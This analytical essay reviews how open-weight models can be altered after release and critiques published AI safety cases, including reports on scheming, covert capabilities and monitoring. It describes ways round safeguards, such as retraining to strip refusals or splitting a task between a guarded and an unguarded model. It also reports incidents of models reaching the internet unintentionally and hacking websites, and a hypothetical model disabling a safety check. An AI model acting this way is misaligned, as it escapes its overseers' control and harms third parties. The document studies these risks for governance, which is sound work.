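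Tools and surrounding software can change what a model can do without altering its weights. A model with a search engine can look up facts it never learned, and a program that divides a long job among many copies of a model can help it finish work it would otherwise leave unfinished.

People can also combine models. Someone might ask a powerful, well-guarded model for the harmless-looking parts of a task and give the rest to a weaker model that refuses nothing, so each developer would see only part of the task.

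Finally, a developer can train a new model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. The new model may pick up many of the original's skills without its refusals, but it may miss skills that rarely appear in the answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was much weaker at hacking than the leading American models.

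### Hosted and downloaded models

A hosted model runs on its developer's computers. Customers can often fine-tune it or connect it to tools, but the developer can inspect their training data, test the result and close accounts. The developer can also repair a faulty safeguard for every user at once. These controls are imperfect because a customer can disguise harmful training data, and distillation may look like ordinary heavy use.

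The developer loses most of these controls once people download the model. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) explains that it becomes hard to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards after the files have spread. If a developer discovers a dangerous ability after release, it can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to switch.

Independence from the developer is also why many people want open weights. A hospital can run a model on its own machines and keep patient records there, and a researcher can study a model without asking permission. Moonshot argues that open models let more organizations check their own software for flaws, including old programs that few people examine.

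### What the frameworks say

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework addresses these changes most explicitly. It requires staff to test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the best surrounding software available, and gives fine-tuning as an example of what to do "if the weights will be released". It also requires a new assessment if OpenAI later publishes an existing model's weights or lets customers fine-tune the model, and the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply.

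A footnote relaxes this for models that OpenAI itself distils, fine-tunes or compresses from a model below the High capability level. These ordinarily need no further safety measures unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in capability. This is sensible when the company knows what it changed and why, but it would be a poor assumption for models changed by outsiders.

METR compared twelve frameworks in December 2025 and found that seven contain promises to draw out a model's full capabilities. Those seven include the frameworks of every developer in the table below except NVIDIA. The table covers the 2025 editions, and the companies have since replaced several of them.

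| Developer | What the framework says about altered models |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Fine-tune during testing if it will release the weights; reassess if release makes earlier reports out of date |
| Anthropic | Test without safety training, and consider the fine-tuning and software a realistic attacker could use |
| Google DeepMind | Add surrounding software, so that tests reflect the systems people are likely to build |
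| Meta | Allow for tools an attacker could add and for the way it plans to release the model |
| Microsoft | Fine-tune for the ability under test and connect whichever tools help most |
| Amazon | Test for the outer limits of dangerous capabilities |
| NVIDIA | No promise to draw out full capabilities, by METR's count |

NVIDIA's silence matters because the company publishes its own open-weight models. Amazon's general wording also matters more now, because Amazon released the weights of a large model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. Testing for "outer limits" could include hostile retraining, but the wording doesn't make clear whether it does.

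Even the better clauses describe a test at one moment. OpenAI acknowledges that such tests give "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what people may later get from a model, and promises to reassess as techniques improve. If a reassessment is worrying, the company can strengthen the safeguards on a hosted model, but it can do little more than recognize its mistake if people have already downloaded the model.

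### OpenAI's worst-case retraining study

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the most dangerous version of it that a capable attacker could produce. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

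The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its general abilities stayed about the same. For biology, they then trained it further on specialist datasets and taught it to use a web browser better. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 competition-style hacking challenges. They left out AI self-improvement because they considered the model far from dangerous in that area.

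They compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had placed below its High level, and of three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

In biology, the retrained model improved greatly, partly because it had stopped refusing. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and scored below o3 on the rest. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model. It was generally the strongest of the open models, usually by a small margin.

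In cybersecurity, retraining barely helped. The model had never refused these tasks, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early. In simulated computer networks, no model succeeded without hints.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either field. The results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

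Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they did not retrain the rival models, so they probably underestimated those models and overstated how much gpt-oss added. They also acknowledge that they could have underestimated the danger, because their datasets were fairly small, their tools were basic, and they did not put back the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

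They also warn developers to consider the absolute risk of an open release as well as the risk it adds to existing models. Otherwise each release can raise the baseline for the next, allowing "risk creep" through a series of small increases that nobody can reverse by withdrawing earlier releases, because their weights are already public.

The study is still the best example of how to include changes made after release in a safety framework. It shows that a developer can test the effects of hostile retraining before release, at a cost small for a frontier company. Its reassuring conclusion applies only to gpt-oss, so a company releasing a stronger model would have to run the experiment again.

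### Moonshot's filtering

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous before anyone could alter it. When the company introduced the model in October 2026, it said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. It aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot had not set out to train a model to hack, but noticed the model's hacking ability growing as the company scaled up the later stages of training. Moonshot traced the growth to security material in the general data and security exercises in the reinforcement learning, then removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

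Moonshot then tested whether the model could exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The figures below are all Moonshot's own, as reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Share of exploit tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the filtering | 90.5% |
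| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released version kept more than four-fifths of the improvement over K3. If the unfiltered model would help an attacker, the released one probably would too, perhaps after a few more attempts.

Retraining could probably also undo the filtering. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, and Moonshot removed the material from the later stages of training. Someone with enough computing power could collect security exercises and repeat the later training with them included. The unfiltered version reached 90.5%, which is a rough guide to how much they might recover. The cost is unknown, because Moonshot compared two versions it had trained itself and did not measure what an outsider could restore.

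The effects of filtering can last longer if a developer filters earlier and more thoroughly. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on data from which they had removed dangerous biology. The models resisted substantial retraining on that subject. But they could still use dangerous information when someone included it in the prompt, so a search tool might defeat the filter without any retraining.

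OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half for gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology tests as a similar OpenAI model without the cuts. A partial reduction may achieve little because a model can learn the same facts from the remaining material.

Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology. A model can learn to program without learning how to grow a virus, but finding a security flaw draws on the same skills as finding any other bug. Moonshot's results fit this, since most of the ability remained after it removed the security material. Publishing the comparison was still useful, and other developers could reasonably do the same. A retraining test would make the comparison much more informative.

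### How long the gap lasts

Leaving altered copies out of a framework does little harm as long as open models are too weak to be dangerous even after retraining. In August 2025, OpenAI found that gpt-oss was this weak. How long this holds for open models in general depends partly on how quickly they catch up with closed ones.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a general index of AI ability to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones. For each open model, he measured the time between the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score and the day the open model's weights came out.

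| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

The gap grows each day until a better open model appears. On 3 December 2026, it was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Ergo, the leading American open model. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap between the best open model and the best model in any laboratory is probably longer.

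The gap between open and closed models is also wider in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. The comparison dates from October, before Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro.

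OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026. If open models stay six or seven months behind in hacking, one could match Astra in March or April 2027. This forecast could easily be wrong, because a test score doesn't capture everything OpenAI considered, and an open developer might filter its data or decide not to release the model. But a framework that leaves out altered copies today may need to cover them within a few months. Some companies take longer than that to revise their frameworks.

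Open models can cause harm even if they lag behind the frontier. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker whose model is half a year out of date can therefore still do damage if their targets take longer than that to update their software.

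In late October, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, asked whether he had underestimated their cyber risks. His *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) describes a wave of critical security flaws that month as the point when the cyber risks of AI started to materialize. The wave is evidence about AI in general and doesn't show that open models were responsible.

A powerful open release can also affect the safeguards on closed models. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protections. The company must announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. An altered copy that no framework covers could therefore lead to weaker safeguards on other models.

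### Who is responsible for the change

Developers who leave altered copies out of scope can argue that whoever changes a model should answer for the result. The modifier knows what data it used and what it wants the model to do. The original developer can't test every alteration, and if it had to answer for all of them, it might never publish weights. A bank that retrains a model to assess loans is better placed than the original developer to check whether the new version discriminates.

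The European Union's AI Act does not itself settle who must comply after someone modifies a general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The European Commission addressed this in guidelines, under which a modifier becomes a provider, with legal duties of its own, only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission looks for a modification that uses more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original model.

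According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning will fall below this level. Anyone whose changes exceed it has to document only those changes and the new training data. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The one-third rule applies only to outsiders, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains. If the original developer trains its own model further, the result counts as the same model at a later stage. The guidelines provide substitute thresholds for outsiders who can't find out or estimate how much computing power went into training the original, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

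In this invented example, a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations. A modifier would have to use more than 10^25 operations to become a provider. Suppose a group removes the model's refusals with 10^22 operations:

10^22 ÷ (3 × 10^25) ≈ 0.03% of the original computing power

The group used only about a thousandth of the threshold amount, although it may have made the model much more dangerous. A firm that used far more to teach the model Icelandic could come closer to the threshold without adding any serious risk.

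The computing power used to modify a model is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of danger. The European Commission can in principle consider other factors, because officials will judge case by case whether a change is significant, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge. The obvious alternative is to measure how much the model's behaviour has changed, but this is also difficult. In a report for the EU's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues describe the problems of setting a threshold based on behaviour and call for experiments on how alterations to a model relate to changes in its behaviour.

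Critics of a narrow scope can argue that the original assessment should cover predictable changes. Developers who publish weights know that someone will remove the model's refusals, because people have done it to many earlier models. OpenAI accepted this for gpt-oss when it wrote that a rigorous assessment should test "a reasonable range of ways" in which a malicious party could modify the model. California's SB 53 also supports this view, since it covers foreseeable risks to which the developer's work materially contributes.

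A rule that makes the modifier responsible depends on the modifier obeying it. A bank or a hospital will probably document its changes if the law requires it, but a criminal group won't. When misuse is deliberate, the original developer may therefore be the last party to test the model for safety.

The original developer keeps some duties in Europe. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk even if they publish the weights, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. It remains unclear how much hostile retraining they have to consider.

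Cost would be a workable way to decide which changes a developer should test. Anthropic's 2023 limit of 1% of the original training cost would include the removal of refusals in the invented example. A developer could test changes up to that limit and leave larger ones to whoever makes them. But modifiers become providers in Europe only above one-third, so nobody would be responsible for changes between 1% and 33%. A percentage also becomes less suitable as models grow. For a $1 billion training run, 1% is $10 million, which is more than most criminals could spend but much less than a skilled government could. A fixed budget based on plausible attackers, like the one in OpenAI's study, avoids that problem.

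Developers could also give outsiders time to test a model before releasing its weights. Moonshot offered K3 and K3.1 Pro through its own service for about a week and a half before the weights were due. In July, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, used that period to examine K3's hacking abilities (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They found that its safeguards did not block work on exploits, so an attacker would have had no refusals to remove. Testers who can use a model only through its service usually can't retrain it as an attacker would. For them to test that too, the developer would have to give them the weights early and be willing to delay the release if they found something serious.

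## What published safety case sketches leave out

Most published safety cases for frontier AI are sketches of how a developer might argue that one danger is under control. Even a perfect argument about that danger gives no reason to think the model is safe in other ways. Readers can easily miss this because people can repeat a safety case's conclusion without its conditions.

### Four sketches

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general method for a developer to argue that its AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe during a set period of deployment. The developer can argue that the systems are unable to cause one, that controls would stop them, that they are trustworthy even though they could cause one, or that credible AI advisers have judged them safe.

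Clymer and colleagues' safety case method addresses catastrophes, so it leaves out smaller harms. Feakins and colleagues quote their definition of a catastrophe as "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". The method also focuses on the decision to deploy, although Clymer and colleagues note that developers could adapt it to decisions about training. The argument assumes that the developer has described the deployment accurately and that nothing important changes during the period the safety case covers.

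The UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, built on the first of these arguments. In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues show how a developer could argue that a model isn't capable enough to pose unacceptable cyber risks. The developer lists ways the model could contribute to an attack, designs tasks to represent each one, chooses the test conditions and reports the results. If the model fails the tasks, the developer infers that it would fail at the real attacks.

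Inferring from failed test tasks that a model can't carry out an attack is sound only if the list of attacks includes the ones that matter, the tasks are no harder than real attacks, and the testers draw out everything the model can do. The last assumption can fail badly. OpenAI's gpt-oss at first scored zero on a set of biology questions only because it refused to answer. Goemans and colleagues present their safety case template as a proof of concept and acknowledge that the specifics are uncertain.

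*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) covers scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Its top claim is that a system is unlikely to cause catastrophic outcomes through scheming. A developer could argue that the model can't scheme, that it can't do serious harm by scheming, or that safeguards would hold even if it tried. Evidence that the model is reasonably aligned could support any of these arguments.

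"Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming" acknowledges that many of the assumptions behind its arguments had not been confidently met when it was published, and that meeting them would take progress on several open research problems. For instance, its first argument, that a model is incapable of scheming, needs tests that a scheming model could not deliberately fail. The sketch also doesn't cover misuse, because a model that openly helps a terrorist who asks for help isn't scheming.

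*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) assumes an AI model that might well be dangerous without safeguards. Its top claim is that safeguards reduce the risk of misuse of an AI assistant to a low level. A hypothetical developer hires people to break the safeguards, measures how much effort it takes, and uses that figure in a mathematical model of how many would-be attackers would give up. For example, if breaking the safeguards takes 100 hours and nine in ten attackers quit before then, the safeguards prevent 90% of the attempts.

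If someone posts a working method online, the effort required falls to minutes and the estimate no longer holds. In the example, the developer therefore keeps updating its estimate during deployment. The example still assumes that the hired testers resemble real attackers, and that the developer has a reasonable idea of how many attackers there are and how easily they give up.

### Anthropic's sabotage reports

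Anthropic has gone beyond sketches and written similar arguments about deployed models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that these models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of misaligned actions contributing to a later catastrophe. They called the document a risk report and did not claim to have reduced the risk to a set level. The pilot (Anthropic, 2025) left out sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and writing code just to pass a particular test.

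In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 reached much the same verdict, with four supporting claims:

1. Models trained in Anthropic's usual way are relatively unlikely to have dangerous, consistent goals of their own.
2. Tests and monitoring found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests.
4. The model's limited ability to reason secretly and carry out long plans would make ambitious harm very difficult under existing safeguards.

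The first claim depends partly on experience with the previous model, Opus 4.5, which people had used widely without seeing warning signs. Anthropic notes that this argument can't show that all its future models will be safe, because it requires a predecessor that is similar and not much weaker. The company is also less confident about models that pursue a dangerous goal only in rare situations, since the tests may not include those situations.

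The scope has changed between versions. The February report excluded threats in which people's harmful intentions play a central role, but its threat model included "more innocent mistakes" by a model in high-stakes settings. Anthropic's April report on Claude Mythos Preview excluded both intentional misuse and "honest mistakes", but still counted harm that a model causes as a side effect of a misaligned action. A model that disabled a safety check to finish a task sooner could fall within the April scope, while one that disabled the check because it misread the code would not.

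The newest full version is the section "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" in the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). It covers Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, and the argument has grown to eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to misbehave without leaving signs that Anthropic would detect. Several later claims depend on this one, because finding no signs of misalignment is reassuring only if a misaligned model would leave some. The first limitation Anthropic lists in the section is that it may have underestimated these capabilities.

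Anthropic's Claim 7 is that its threat modelling is sufficient. It names eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as copying itself outside the company, poisoning the training data of later models or influencing decisions in a major government. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds the list useful but rejects the claim. A developer that prepares for eight dangers and then shows it can handle them has learned little about dangers it didn't list.

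Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic would notice a problem in time. By his account, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times in evaluations and hacked real websites in three incidents, and Anthropic found out only when it reviewed its records after the events at OpenAI. Much of the August argument about catching misbehaviour concerns everyday internal use, where monitoring may be better. But the argument still relies on Anthropic noticing warning signs in its own records, so these incidents are a good reason not to be too confident in it.

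He also objects to excluding honest mistakes, because much of what went wrong at OpenAI looked to him like incidental damage by models pursuing other aims. I think this objection is only partly fair. By his own summary, Anthropic's definition of harm-inducing misalignment includes unintended harm. But the definition excludes a model that carelessly starts many other agents, without any bad aim, and loses track of them.

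Anthropic's rating of the risk has risen slightly over the year, from "very low but not negligible" in February to very low but higher than for earlier models in April, and then to low in August. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the company updated the assessment in November, in the system card for Mythos 5.2, as a set of changes from the earlier one.

Outside reviewers have checked some of this work. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged the evidence in the Opus 4.6 report generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had only Anthropic's internal version of the report to work from and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted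 the review, but made no redactions. A review on those terms can find flaws in the reasoning but can't establish whether the underlying evidence is right.

### What each one leaves out

The table below marks each gap as explicit or implicit.

| Document | Hazards left out | Life stages left out | Actors left out | Severity left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clymer and colleagues, 2024 | None by type | Training (explicit) | Anyone missing from the developer's description of the deployment (implicit) | Harm below a catastrophe (explicit) |
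| Goemans and colleagues, 2024 | Everything except cyberattack (explicit) | Most of development (implicit) | Attackers outside the chosen scenarios (implicit) | Whatever the developer considers acceptable (implicit) |
| Balesni and colleagues, 2024 | Everything except scheming (explicit) | Most of development (implicit) | People who misuse the model (implicit) | Harm below a catastrophe (explicit) |
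| Misuse example, 2025 | Everything except misuse (explicit) | Use before deployment (implicit) | People who never face the safeguards, such as some staff (implicit) | Whatever the developer considers low risk (implicit) |
| Anthropic's misalignment reports, 2026 | Honest mistakes (explicit since April) | Risks from future models, apart from ways present ones could corrupt them (explicit) | People who misuse the model on purpose (explicit) | Harm below a catastrophe (explicit) |

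The researchers mostly say which hazard they chose. They less often say which actors and stages of a model's life they leave out, so readers of a short summary are most likely to miss those gaps. Anthropic states the limits of its reports most clearly, and its reports are the only ones here that discuss in detail a model working inside the company that developed it.

The sketches partly fill one another's gaps. A developer could use the cyber template for hacking, the scheming sketch for hidden goals and the misuse example for filters against misuse. But none of the five would apply to a chatbot that encourages individual users to harm themselves, because nobody is attacking anything, the model has no hidden goal, and any resulting deaths may never meet developers' definition of a catastrophe.

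### From a narrow claim to "safe to deploy"

Suppose a developer wants to show that its model can't materially help a novice attacker, so it recruits 800 people with no security training and gives them 40 hours to break into a simulated company network. Half use the model and half use a search engine.

| Group | People | Successful break-ins | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the model | 400 | 24 | 6% |
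| With a search engine | 400 | 16 | 4% |

The difference is 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a slight hindrance to 5 points of help. The developer can then claim the following:

*Version 1.0 of the model, with its filters on and no tools except a code editor, probably raises a novice's chance of breaking into a network like this one within 40 hours by no more than about 5 percentage points.*

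Someone still has to decide whether an increase of up to 5 percentage points is material. If novices made 1,000 such attempts a year, it would mean up to 50 more break-ins. If the developer had tested only 200 people, the same success rates would have given a margin of error of about 6 points, and it could not have ruled out an effect of 8 points.

A press release probably won't contain that sentence. Each statement below is shorter or broader than the one before it and needs another assumption.

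| Statement | What it assumes beyond the test |
| --- | --- |
| The model gave these novices little help | Nothing, if 5 points counts as little |
| The model gives novices little help | Real networks are no easier to break into, and nobody adds better tools |
| The model gives attackers little help | Experts gain no more from it than novices do |
| The model poses little cyber risk | It won't attack anything without being asked, inside the company or outside |
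| The model is safe to deploy | Every other hazard is under control |

Skilled attackers may gain much more from the model than novices. Novices might fail because they don't know what to ask, whereas experts could use the model for the one slow step in a plan they already have. The trial included no experts, so its results aren't evidence either way about them.

Tools added later could also change the result. If the developer connects the model to a program that scans networks and retries failed attacks automatically, the novice may no longer need much technical knowledge. The claim about version 1.0 would still be true, but customers would be using a different system.

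A model used internally can be dangerous even without a novice attacker. Staff may run the model without filters, and it may act for hours without anyone directing it. In the Hugging Face breach, no attacker asked the model for help, so a test of how much a model helps attackers would not have revealed the danger.

The claim in the last row goes furthest beyond the evidence. A trial about hacking gives no evidence on biological weapons, self-harm or job losses, so a developer that calls the model safe to deploy implies that it has dealt with those risks some other way. It may have, but readers can't tell from this safety case.

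Real documents contain similar jumps in reasoning. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses four risks (sabotage, automated research, and known and new kinds of chemical and biological weapons) and rates each as low or very low. "With this in mind", Anthropic concludes that its AI development and deployment to date "pass a societal cost-benefit test". The test weighs the benefits of the company's activities in general against only these four catastrophic risks. A societal test should also include the risks that Anthropic leaves to other teams, so the four assessments don't establish the conclusion, though it may well be right.

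A narrow claim can also fail because its conditions are false. The February edition listed filters that screen conversations in real time among the protections against chemical and biological weapons. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that, according to the August edition, these filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, and that Anthropic downgraded its February verdict. Even if the filters worked perfectly wherever they were on, an argument about how hard they are to evade would not apply to those exchanges.

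### The critique from established practice

Feakins and colleagues compare AI safety cases with those for aircraft, nuclear plants and other dangerous systems. They think AI researchers have borrowed the name and the basic idea but too little of the method. Researchers justify using safety cases partly by their success in other industries, but that justification fails if developers don't also adopt the practices that made safety cases work there.

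One safety case practice is to describe the system and its setting, identify what could go wrong, and then make an argument that addresses those hazards. AI researchers have often started instead with a danger they were already worried about, such as scheming. Feakins and colleagues find it unclear which hazards a frontier AI safety case should include, and they ask who should decide. In other fields, hazards are sources of physical or environmental harm and, increasingly, some psychological harm.

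A severity threshold removes some hazards from consideration before anyone has assessed their risk. One example is a badly specified goal, which engineers already recognize as a hazard in AI. In ordinary safety engineering, they would list it from the start, even if it couldn't cause billions of dollars of damage and the model wasn't superintelligent and scheming. They would then estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and use that estimate to decide how much work to put into preventing it.

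Starting with a full list of hazards also shows when a remedy for one makes another worse. Feakins and colleagues describe a developer that can't remove all dangerous material from its training data, so it uses human ratings to train the model to refuse harmful requests. This kind of training can make a model more sycophantic, which a safety case about weapons alone would leave out. In established practice, a named "risk owner" would have to accept the added sycophancy or spend more on reducing it, and record the decision. British practice requires owners to keep reducing a risk until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

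Feakins and colleagues also warn against "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. A case written after the model is finished is especially vulnerable to this, because the developer can no longer easily change the design. They also criticize a proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case", because decisions at different stages affect one another.

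Their own example has the gap they criticize. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", but the argument beneath it covers only two hazards, deceptive alignment and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. It omits cyberattacks, so evidence on both hazards would still not establish the goal. They intend the example as a basic illustration and plan to develop it further. Still, if safety case specialists can leave this gap, an AI developer in a hurry could easily do the same.

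The critique also calls for some things it can't provide. Car makers have an international standard that specifies how much risk reduction each hazard needs, but frontier AI has no equivalent. Feakins and colleagues expect many of their field's quantitative methods to work poorly on systems this unpredictable. A developer could follow their process and still have to guess most of the probabilities.

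### A template for one part

The natural defence of the sketches is that they were never meant to show that a whole system is safe. Goemans and colleagues called theirs a template for one kind of capability. Safety cases for aircraft also contain separate arguments about separate components, so an analysis of the brakes does not need to cover the wings. It is sensible to work out how to argue about hacking before attempting an argument that covers every risk.

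I find this convincing as a defence of the researchers, but it doesn't defend a developer that relies on one part as though it were the whole. Someone still has to write the argument that joins the parts, and that argument needs its own evidence.

It has to show, first of all, that the list of hazards is reasonably complete, which is the point on which Mowshowitz and Anthropic disagree. It also has to add up the remaining risks. If a model poses ten independent risks, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the chance of at least one is:

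1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%

A reviewer might accept each of the ten safety cases but find the combined risk unacceptable. The risks are also unlikely to be independent, because several arguments may rely on the same safeguard. If the safety cases covering hacking, sabotage and weapons all depend on one monitoring system, a fault in it weakens all three at once.

No developer appears to have published a safety case that covers every hazard it has identified for a frontier model. Full safety cases for training are still only a goal at OpenAI. Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest because they cover several hazards, but the August edition has only three core threat models, and cyberattack isn't one of them. Mowshowitz finds the omission odd, although he understands the argument that hacking alone may not be catastrophic enough to include.

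Anthropic's policy doesn't require a single combined argument about safety either. Anthropic recommends that developers make a separate "strong argument" about the danger at each capability threshold. The Risk Reports end with an overall judgement of risks and benefits, but in the February edition it took up less than one page of more than 100.

Reviewers may also agree with a section's conclusion but dispute a step in its reasoning, and a single overall verdict would not show that disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

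A hazard log, one of the tools Feakins and colleagues recommend, would take less work than a full safety case. The developer would list every hazard it has identified, including those it leaves to other policies, and track what it is doing about each. For self-harm, the entry might name the product team responsible and the test it uses. An empty entry would let outsiders see and question an exclusion that would otherwise be implicit.
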